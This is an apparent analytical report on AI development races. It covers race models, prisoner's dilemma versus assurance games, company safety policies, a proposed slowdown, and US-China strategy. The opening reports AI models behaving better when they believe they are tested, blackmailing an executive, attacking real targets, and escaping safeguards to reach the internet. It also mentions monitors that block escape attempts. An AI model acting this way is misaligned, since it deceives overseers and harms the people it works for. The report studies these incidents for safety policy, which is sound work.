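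Good test results are also harder to trust if a model can tell it is being tested. Joe Needham and co-authors found in 2025 that leading models could often distinguish tests from real use. In one version of Anthropic's blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, but in only 7% of those in which it said it was being tested. The model's stated belief may not have caused the difference, but a model that behaves better when it says it is being tested could look safer in a test than it is in real use.

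In hacking tests, a model that thinks it is in a simulation has less reason to hold back. This is a plausible explanation for Claude's four break-ins. Anthropic tested this explanation by editing a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still attacked the target.

The companies have therefore added defences that don't depend on a model's good behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic monitor that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI has extended its monitoring to training and testing, but in September it said the AI industry hadn't solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep responsibly scaling "at maximum speed for much longer", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior,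 vows transparency*.

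## Why AI developers race and what racing does to safety

The leading AI companies could choose to slow down at any time. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and resistance from President Trump among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown.

Being first could be worth a great deal. According to *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), companies could capture a significant fraction of the world's $100 trillion annual output by automating human labour. Safety work delays that reward and uses resources that could go into the next model. For example, OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that monitoring its models takes about 20% as much compute as running them.

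Most of the harm from an AI accident falls on people other than the developer. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can earn an extra $20 billion by releasing a model early, but doing so adds a 1% chance of a catastrophe that would destroy the company and cost everyone else $100 trillion. Releasing early is profitable for the company because its expected loss is only $10 billion, even though everyone else's expected loss is $1 trillion.

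### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to show that a race can be dangerous even if every team would lose everything in a disaster. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

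A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and let Δ (delta) be the leader's advantage. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can let it win, which is worth (1 − e)·s to the follower on average. To overtake, the follower must choose a safety level below s − Δ, so winning is worth slightly less than s − Δ. Overtaking pays if

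s − Δ > (1 − e)·s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. The table shows the result when Δ is 0.2.

| Enmity e | Leader's safety | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

The follower never wins in this model, but the threat of being overtaken makes the leader cut its precautions. It cuts more when its lead is smaller, so with e at 0.5, reducing the lead from 0.2 to 0.05 raises the probability of disaster from 60% to 90%.

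Armstrong and colleagues give the same rule, but it describes the best case. As long as the follower loses, its safety level doesn't affect its payoff, so it might cut precautions further than it has good reason to. A leader that expected this would have to cut its own precautions further too. With Δ at 0.2 and e at 0.5, the leader's safety could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on this model to study a promise by AI companies to share extraordinarily large profits. If companies could expect a share even after losing the race, they would have less reason to take risks to win.

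### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum μ (mu). If μ is large, the most capable team usually wins. If μ is small, a team can gain a lot by cutting precautions. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when μ is 1.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
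|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, even its own | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger. When capabilities are public, it does so because the top two teams tend to be closer together. The average gap between them is a third of μ with two teams and a sixth of μ with five.

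Adding teams can make disaster less likely, however, when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. With e at 0.5 and μ at 6, going from two teams to five lowers the probability of disaster from 2.1% to 0.5%. Only weak teams cut precautions in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

More surprisingly, the race in the model is safest when nobody knows how capable any team is. Without that information, a team must set its precautions for an average race, while a leader that knows a rival is close behind has to respond by taking fewer. AI companies publish test scores and hire one another's staff, so they have a fairly good idea of where they stand. This doesn't mean they should become more secretive, because secrecy can undermine trust and make agreements harder to reach, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge.

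In this highly simplified model, the teams choose their precautions once, the race has a single winner, and safety never makes an AI more useful.

### Prisoner's dilemma or problem of trust

Many people describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios does in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In such a race, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. An agreement not to race is hard to sustain because each side gains by breaking it.

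*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models this race between two economies, defining each one's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. An economy that slows down to improve safety therefore becomes less secure if its rival keeps going. But the formula has no term for a catastrophe, so racing makes an economy more secure by definition. The paper justifies this by treating defeat by a rival as an immediate danger and misalignment as a later one, which is doubtful if AI is already improving as fast as METR's figures suggest.

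If the players do care about catastrophe, the game can change. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes a race in which a team either always follows safety precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or never does. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) calculates average winnings for two such teams. The table uses its figures for three levels of risk, the chance that a reckless team suffers a disaster and wins nothing.

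| Risk | Both careful | Reckless against a careful rival | Careful against a reckless rival | Both reckless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 59 | 85 | 5.4 | 48 |
| 70% | 59 | 36 | 5.4 | 20 |
| 95% | 59 | 6.1 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

At 30% this is a prisoner's dilemma, because a team does better by being reckless whether its rival is careful or reckless. At 70% a team does best by copying its rival, so two careful teams have no reason to change, and neither do two reckless ones. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each team will be careful if it can be sure that the other will be too. At 95% a team does best by being careful whatever its rival does. The prisoner's dilemma gives way to the assurance game at 51.5%, and caution becomes the best choice against any rival at 92.1%.

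Hardly anyone thinks the risk from today's AI development is above 51.5%, but that boundary depends on scoring a disaster as zero. If a team scored it as −200, a risk of 20% would be enough to turn the race into an assurance game.

The calculation also assumes that a disaster doesn't hurt the careful team. If it destroyed everyone's winnings, a careful team facing a reckless rival at 95% risk would average only 0.27 instead of 5.4, and it would do better by being reckless too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the general point that a disaster that strikes everyone harms a company equally whether it or its rival caused it. The harm therefore doesn't affect the company's decision whether to wait, however large the disaster would be.

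This reasoning is correct if the rival will go ahead anyway and is just as likely to cause a disaster. But a company's choice does change the risk of disaster if waiting persuades the rival to wait, or if one company's AI would be safer than the other's. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the follower stays behind because it could win only with a more dangerous AI.

A company can therefore have a strong reason to join an agreement even if it has almost no reason to hold back without one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to favour a moratorium, using a model of two countries in which the one with better AI isn't certain to win.

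### How safety research affects the race

Better safety methods reduce the risk from any given AI, but they can also make racing more attractive. Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe found this effect in a model of competition over risky technologies.

Suppose a company would gain 10 by rushing and lose 50 in a disaster. If rushing brings a 30% chance of disaster, the expected loss is 15, so the company holds back. If safety research halves that chance to 15%, the expected loss falls to 7.5, so the company rushes and the risk of disaster rises from zero to 15%.

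This can happen only if fear of an accident was holding the company back. If the company was already rushing, the same research would cut the risk from 30% to 15%. The companies have mostly been rushing already, though OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that fear of accidents sometimes slows them down.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds a more favourable effect of safety progress. In its model, two companies repeatedly choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. The danger depends on how far the more capable of their AIs exceeds a safety threshold, which rises as safety research progresses. At intermediate levels of danger, the companies could settle into either racing or pacing themselves. Faster safety progress favours pacing, presumably because companies don't have to wait as long for safety to catch up. But racing can remain stable even if safety improves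 almost as fast as companies can develop AI. Companies that expect each other to race may therefore need an agreement as well as better safety research.

Racing also affects safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI advances twice as fast, each generation of systems has half as long to help with safety research before a more capable one replaces it. This matters most to people who hope AI will help align AI.

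### Company policies that depend on rivals

Some companies' safety policies allow them to change their safeguards in response to competitors. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets the safeguards it requires for models with dangerous abilities. Under the new version, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, to announce any adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

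Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy already contained a similar exception. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its promise to stop training more capable models if it couldn't guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that such promises made little sense for one company while its competitors raced ahead. The new policy did commit Anthropic to delaying development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

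One reasonable argument for these exceptions is that a company's restraint may prevent little harm once a rival has released an equally dangerous system. But if every company may relax its safeguards when a rival does, a single careless release can lead all of them to do so. Armstrong and colleagues describe such a process, in which teams keep cutting their precautions slightly in response to one another. Anthropic's 2026 commitment also fits their model, in which only a team with a lead can be careful without falling behind.

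Release schedules have come under similar pressure. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for testing the safety of new models from months to days. Automation may have made the tests more efficient, as OpenAI said, but a person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

### Amodei's proposal to slow down

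By early 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was arguing that companies couldn't solve this problem alone. *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei* quotes him as saying that the intense commercial race would make it increasingly hard to work on the risk of AI acting on its own, and that he believed "the only solution is legislation".

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the AI of the time was too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares studying that AI to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. With today's models, he argues, an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

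He gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is the attack on Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

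His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. This needs government support, partly because competition law may forbid such agreements.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

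The first step matters most if the race is an assurance game, because companies that would hold back if others did need to know that the others are doing so. If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, knowing what rivals do isn't enough, and governments would have to make racing less profitable.

### How other companies responded

Sam Altman of OpenAI had already told staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). He called Amodei's plan for evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. He added that slower progress would be well worth it and that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

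*Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) collects the other reactions. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details needed work. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Earlier in the summer, Musk had suggested that companies spend a week or two testing each other's new models, since competitors have an incentive to find faults. Competitors also have an incentive to exaggerate faults, so someone neutral would have to judge the results.

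Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed deliberate pacing but said a handful of companies must not control it. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected more strongly. He didn't want a few companies from one country to write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". The objection is serious because an agreement that limits progress could also protect the companies already ahead. But it is a better argument for having governments set the limits than for having no limits.

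Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed a coordinated slowdown. Zuckerberg's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed the July statement *Pacing the Frontier*, as had Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Fortune (2026). Zuckerberg's refusal matters because in an assurance game, a single strong competitor that keeps racing can make the others unwilling to hold back.

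Others doubted that a slowdown was possible or that the companies meant it. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute called the necessary cooperation "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world, as Huamani and Chan report. Earlier in the year, in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said there was "zero chance" of a slowdown and that Musk would never take part. Musk has since said he supports one, which requires little of him.

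### What the companies have given up

What companies delay is better evidence than what they say. OpenAI and Anthropic have announced three delays since the Hugging Face attack.

| Announced | Company | What it delayed | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, on its newest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run for longer | The Hugging Face attack and signs of a new model's dangerous hacking ability |
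| September 2026 | OpenAI | Training of its most powerful models | An internal model got around safeguards and reached the internet |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model until at least January | General safety and security concerns, not a particular incident |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains the August delay, and Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, covers the other two delays. The August delay came at an awkward time for OpenAI. Its revenue had grown 18% in a quarter to $6.7 billion, but Anthropic's was more than $11.5 billion, and some OpenAI investors were disappointed.

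In a strict prisoner's dilemma, no company would give up anything on its own. These delays are only weak evidence that the companies are not in one, because each also had private reasons to avoid another embarrassing incident, and outsiders can't easily distinguish a pause for safety from a training run that is going badly. OpenAI was also short of computing power. In September it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan to save capacity, according to Siddiqui.

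Anthropic also announced that it will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on improving future ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law that would require a similar wait. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that the legal wait would be 60 to 90 days.

If a company normally takes six months to get from one frontier model to the next, a 14-day wait adds at most 8% to that time, and a 60- to 90-day wait adds at most 33–49%. The real effect would be smaller, since researchers could keep working with older models during the wait. The difference between the two waits roughly fits the theory, which predicts that a company will accept a short delay alone but will want a law to bind its rivals before it accepts a long one.

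OpenAI likewise argues, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), that a company holding back alone can fall behind, while shared rules would let each company know what its rivals must do. OpenAI wants limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each threshold. It hasn't said exactly where the first threshold would be.

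OpenAI decided to publish how well its models have predicted text over time, to help create a common measure of progress. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information about capabilities makes a race more dangerous. But they assume the teams can't make agreements, and an agreement to limit capabilities can't work unless somebody measures those capabilities.

### Whether markets reward safety

Zuckerberg and Huang think competition already makes companies careful. Zuckerberg says AI companies face "significant liability" for harm and have the responsibility and the incentive to train their models safely. Huang says a company should pace itself until it is confident that the market will appreciate its product, and that market forces make new laws unnecessary.

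Developers have a commercial reason to prevent many kinds of failure. A business won't keep paying for an agent that deletes its files or leaks its customers' data, so some alignment research makes products more valuable. The model by Armstrong and colleagues leaves this out because it treats safety purely as a disadvantage. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* adds that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

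Amodei describes another way competition can improve safety, which he calls a race to the top. When people join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

This is Amodei's own account of his company's influence, so it deserves some caution. But within days OpenAI copied his commitment to outside evaluators. Anthropic's shares also rose about 8% in early trading on news of its November delay, though one morning's trading is weak evidence of how investors would react to a delay that lost the company its lead.

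Amodei admits a tension in this strategy, since being ahead gives a company more influence over others but also speeds up the whole field. Every company that considers itself the most responsible has the same reason to try to lead.

Markets are also better at punishing failures that people can see. Nick Reese, a former US Homeland Security official, suggests judging AI companies like airlines, which succeed by being punctual and not crashing. Reputation can help make aviation safer, but the industry also has strict regulators, and competition has still led to disaster. Boeing developed the 737 MAX under pressure from Airbus's more efficient A320neo, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Boeing later paid billions of dollars. If an AI system behaved well until it was powerful enough to take over, customers would see no such failures beforehand and would have nobody to sue afterwards.

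What a company can pay also limits its liability. The $1 trillion company in the earlier example could cover at most 1% of a $100 trillion catastrophe. The threat of lawsuits gives it a strong reason to prevent a break-in that costs a few billion dollars, but far too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes.

Lawmakers could strengthen the incentive before anything goes badly wrong. Aguirre proposes strict liability for systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence, which means their developers would pay for harm even if they weren't negligent. Developers of more limited systems would get legal protection. This would give companies a financial reason to build the safer, more limited systems, although a company that expected superintelligence to bring in trillions might still accept the risk.

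## Whether leading in AI would let one state dominate the others

Governments may race to build superintelligence because they fear being conquered if they lose, whereas a company that loses may go bankrupt. Some strategists expect that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could overpower all the others.

The argument is that a state whose AI does most AI research would pull further and further ahead of its rivals, then turn that lead into military and economic superiority before they could respond. Amadori and colleagues list possible means, including tightly coordinated drone swarms, automated factories, and systems that make an enemy's battlefield information untrustworthy.

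### What a three-month lead is worth

Suppose two rivals improve along exactly the same curve, but one is three months behind. In the growth equation dA/dt = k·A^r, let the leader start at A = 1, with k = 1 per year. If r is 1, A equals e^t, and the leader is always e^0.25, or 1.28, times ahead. If r is 1.5, A equals (1 − t/2)^(−2), and the leader's advantage after t years is

((1 − (t − 0.25)/2)/(1 − t/2))²

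| r | Leader's advantage after 1 year | After 1.9 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.26 times | 1.24 times | 1.13 times |
| 1 | 1.28 times | 1.28 times | 1.28 times |
| 1.5 | 1.6 times | 12 times | none: growth became infinite |

So the first step depends on the kind of growth. If growth is slower than exponential, the lead slowly shrinks. If it is faster, the lead widens, mostly at the very end. With r at 1.5, the advantage grows from 12 times after 1.9 years to 676 times after 1.99 years.

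A lead can also become large without a singularity. If growth stays exponential but becomes ten times as fast, a three-month lead is worth a factor of e^2.5, again about 12. Ord lists this among the dangers of self-improvement because a wider gap between the leader and a rival a few months behind makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. The gap also depends on his generation time, the time it takes to build each new AI. If that is six months, a rival three months behind is never more than one generation behind. If AI cuts it to one month, the same rival is three generations behind.

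In each of these cases, though, the follower reaches the leader's present level three months later, and the gap closes once growth slows near some ceiling. The leader has to use its advantage to achieve something lasting before then, which is most of the difficulty.

### Turning better AI into military power

Nuclear weapons are the biggest obstacle to one state using a lead in AI to dominate the others. Suppose a state hides 100 missile launchers on submarines and trucks, and an attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one. The attacker would destroy all of them only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per launcher, it would succeed 90% of the time, which still leaves a one-in-ten chance of losing one or more cities.

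The chances of disabling each launcher might not be independent, because a cyberattack on the system that sends launch orders could disable them all at once. This seems to me the most worrying version of the argument. But the attacker couldn't rehearse the attack against the real target. It would have to risk its own cities on a prediction that the attack would work, perhaps one made by an AI that it had no way to check.

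Weapons also take time to build. The F-35 fighter took about 14 years from the main development contract to its first operational squadron. AI could greatly shorten the design work, but building factories, obtaining materials and running tests would still take longer than three months. Software weapons need no factories, so a short lead is much more dangerous in hacking than in missile defence.

Economic superiority would come more slowly. If two economies started out equal and the leader's grew by 30% a year while its rival's grew by 3%, the leader's would be about ten times larger after ten years. Even that might not be enough to dominate the rival. North Korea's economy is roughly a thousandth the size of America's, yet the United States can't overpower it without risking heavy losses, because North Korea has nuclear weapons.

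None of this rules out a decisive advantage. A long enough lead would give a state time to build factories as well as software, and a system far better than people at science might discover something no strategist has thought of. But the argument that a leading state could dominate the others depends on either a lead of years or a very fast way to disable nuclear forces, and a small head start in AI research does not by itself provide either.

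### How leads leak away

The leading state would also have to protect its models from theft. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. A rival that stole a copy would immediately have a model as good as the leader's.

Rivals can catch up without stealing anything. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable one and let anyone download its weights, the numbers that make up the model. A follower that knows a method works can skip much of the search for one, and it can train its own model on the outputs of the leader's model.

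A leader could protect itself by keeping its best models private. American companies already have unreleased models stronger than those they sell. But a company that withholds its best models for long gives up the revenue that pays for the next ones. A thief with few chips would also benefit less from a stolen model than its owner, because the thief could run fewer copies of it to do research.

### The case for winning the race

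Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* compares superintelligence to the technology that decided the 1991 Gulf War, when a coalition with weapons a couple of decades ahead defeated one of the world's largest armies in a 100-hour ground campaign. He expects AI to squeeze decades of military progress into a few years. He would much rather the United States and its allies had such an advantage than China.

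Amadori and colleagues describe a position in which democracies would stay ahead in AI and use their lead to press other states into accepting limits on the spread of advanced AI, and perhaps democratic reforms. Its supporters don't want a war. They see racing as necessary because they take China seriously as a contender, and they don't confidently predict that the democracies will win.

Aschenbrenner's stronger argument is about safety: a country with a two-year lead can spend some of that time on alignment, which a two-month lead wouldn't allow. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues supports him, since only a team with a real lead can be careful without losing the race. However, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Mowshowitz warns that an all-out American effort to gain such a lead could force China to respond in kind when it had not been trying very hard. Both would then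 go faster, perhaps with the same gap between them.

He is less sure than many that a bid for monopoly would start a war. A rival would have to be convinced enough about superintelligence to risk everything before anyone had built it, and states have rarely launched preventive strikes, even when doing so made strategic sense.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang predict that states will threaten to sabotage any AI project that could give a rival dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not calling for attacks.

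Training a frontier model takes huge, conspicuous data centres. A rival could recruit an insider to corrupt the work, attack the computers over a network or, as a last resort, bomb the site. Any one rival might be able to stop the project, so a state that expects sabotage has little reason to start one. To keep the threat limited, the plan would put data centres far from cities, distinguish acceptable projects from destabilising ones, and use AI-assisted inspections.

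Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for something everyone can see, whereas sabotage has to come before a rival succeeds, when it may be very unclear what the rival is doing. Suppose one large AI project in 50 is really a dash for superintelligence, and spies correctly flag 90% of those but wrongly flag 5% of the others. A state that sabotaged every flagged project would then be right only about 27% of the time.

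Mowshowitz adds that for the threat to work, each state must believe that its rivals take superintelligence seriously and would act to stop it. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly gambled that nobody would go far enough to prevent it. Sabotage might also delay development by only a few months, since developers keep backups, and it should get harder as AI takes over more of the work and checks that work for errors.

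*Against racing to AGI* favours deterrence more than Mowshowitz does, partly because deterrence would slow both sides instead of speeding them up. But the paper finds it implausible that deterrence could halt progress for good. It also warns that deterrence would become dangerous if AI projects became so resistant to hacking and other sabotage that only missile strikes could stop them. Deterrence itself makes this more likely, because any state that expects sabotage has a reason to harden its data centres. I expect deterrence to slow progress for a while, but with a growing risk of war.

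### A race to a system nobody controls

The arguments so far assume that the winner controls its AI. Aguirre disagrees. He expects AGI to "absorb and seek power rather than grant it", and says AI itself would inevitably win an unchecked race. On the Clearer Thinking podcast, Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, questioned whether it even makes sense to say that someone could control a superintelligence.

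The possibility that the leader in AI would dominate other states can affect a state's decision to race, even if the state isn't certain of it. Suppose two equal rivals each have a 10% chance of causing a shared disaster if they are careful. Racing would raise one state's chance of finishing first, if there is no disaster, from 50% to 60%, but would double the chance of disaster to 20%. Count a win as 1, a disaster as 0 and a rival's win as v. Caution is then worth 0.9·(0.5 + 0.5v), and racing is worth 0.8·(0.6 + 0.4v). Racing is better only if v is below about 0.23, which means the state considers a rival's win much closer to a disaster than to its own win.

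If racing raised the risk only from 10% to 11%, it would be worthwhile for any v below about 0.89, and nearly every government would race. People can therefore agree about China but disagree about racing because they differ on how much haste adds to the danger. If the rival speeds up too, racing still adds danger but no longer improves the chance of winning.

A democracy could win the race, keep its superintelligence under control, and still be taken over by a few people. Amadori and colleagues note that whoever operates a superintelligence could escape the checks on their power, and that an engineer or hacker might plant a hidden way to take command of it.

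### The United States and China in late 2026

America's largest advantage is in chips. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, says China is "probably many years behind" in chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He is defending his government's export restrictions, so his estimate deserves some caution. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the restrictions again, including for overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. The most advanced Nvidia chip China can buy with a licence is the second-tier H200.

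Unequal compute would change the lead calculation. If one country had a tenth of its rival's compute for automated research, for example, the two wouldn't follow the same growth curve. With λ at 0.8 in the growth equation, the better-equipped country's research would go about six times as fast at the same level of efficiency, so its lead would widen even under exponential growth.

China is years behind in chips, but its best downloadable models are only some months behind the best American models on sale. So far, this fits the history of copying better than it fits a widening lead. Automated research could change that by making chips matter more.

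American officials now use "super intelligence", or SI, for ordinary AI too, because President Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and has ordered the change in government documents. In September the White House and China's State Council announced the same channel for reporting incidents, but the White House called them "SI incidents" and the State Council called them "AI incidents" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

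Chinese officials have meanwhile begun to discuss superintelligence in the stricter sense. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that a government safety framework warns that AI may start to accelerate itself. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, notes that the essay doesn't call for slowing down and may not signal a change of policy. It seems to him that Chinese AI companies believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. Deterrence by sabotage requires a shared belief in superintelligence, which doesn't exist yet if he is right.

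Trump and Xi Jinping did at least agree in September to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up the incident channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to report. By mid-November the two governments had still not published a threshold, a staffing plan or a procedure for what follows an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning that one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. The Hugging Face break-in makes that easy to imagine, because a runaway American agent in a Chinese data centre would look a lot like sabotage.

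When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent. Trump said they would also agree on "joint guardrails". *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two leaders expect to meet once more this year, at the G20 summit in Miami.

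These agreements could prevent an accidental war, but they don't address the race itself. Both leaders had rebuffed calls to slow AI development, according to *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026), and Bessent still describes a technological lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

### What each view recommends

People who expect a controllable superintelligence tend to favour racing or deterrence. Those who expect to lose control of it want a halt that each side can verify. Those who expect AI to behave like earlier technologies think ordinary regulation is enough.

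| Policy | Works best if | Fails badly if |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | The leader can control its AI and keep its lead | Nobody can control the AI, or a rival attacks first |
| Deterrence by sabotage | States can recognise dangerous projects and stop them with limited force | Developers hide or harden their projects, or sabotage leads to war |
| Verified halt | Inspectors can find and monitor nearly all advanced chips | One state cheats for long enough to gain a decisive lead |
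| Ordinary regulation | AI improves gradually and its failures are easy to see | AI improves faster than lawmakers can act |

Of the strategies for AI development, racing and halting have the worst failures, in opposite directions. The research organisation RAND recommends that the United States spend money now to keep its options open rather than bet on either one, according to Clark in *Import AI 473*.

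A government that knows where the advanced chips are can enforce export controls, judge whether a rival is preparing a rush to build superintelligence, and check compliance with a treaty. Because this ability is useful under several policies, it seems sensible to develop it before settling the larger argument. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *Is AI really getting out of control?* that governments should take the fear of losing control seriously, but not use it as a pretext for entrenching American companies or escalating the rivalry with China.

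### What a verified halt would need

Aguirre would first have developers measure and report how much compute they use to train and run AI, and inspectors would need technical means to confirm the figures. Governments would then cap both uses. The cap on running AI matters because a data centre full of automated researchers can look much like one serving customers. Chips could enforce the caps using security features like those in modern phones. He thinks this is feasible because only a handful of companies make the specialised hardware.

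Large AI projects are hard to hide. A hundred thousand H100 chips draw 70 megawatts before cooling, as much as a fair-sized town. But if algorithms keep tripling in efficiency each year, after three years the same result would need only 3,700 chips and 2.6 megawatts, and the chips would fit in an ordinary warehouse. A fixed cap on computing power would therefore become too loose and too hard to police. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly during a halt, since many of their gains depend on ever larger training runs, but a lasting agreement would still have to lower the cap over time or restrict some research as well.

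Inspectors would only need to catch a cheating state before it gained a decisive lead. If AI grew at the exponential rate in the first table, a state that cheated for three months would get only 1.28 times ahead. If its AI had already begun to improve explosively, catching it after three months might be far too late. A halt is therefore much easier to verify before AI research is fully automated than afterwards.

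### Regulation in the United States

No law in force in the United States would impose anything like this. The states have gone furthest. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #170*.

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators, who could help confirm that the United States was complying with an international agreement. But either company could withdraw its promise, and only a law would also bind their competitors.

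The federal bill GAAIA shows how hard it is to pass such a law in Congress. According to Hashim's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, House Democrats didn't want to give the Republicans a victory before the midterm elections, and Republican leaders in the House were reportedly sceptical too. The elections are now over, which removes the first obstacle.
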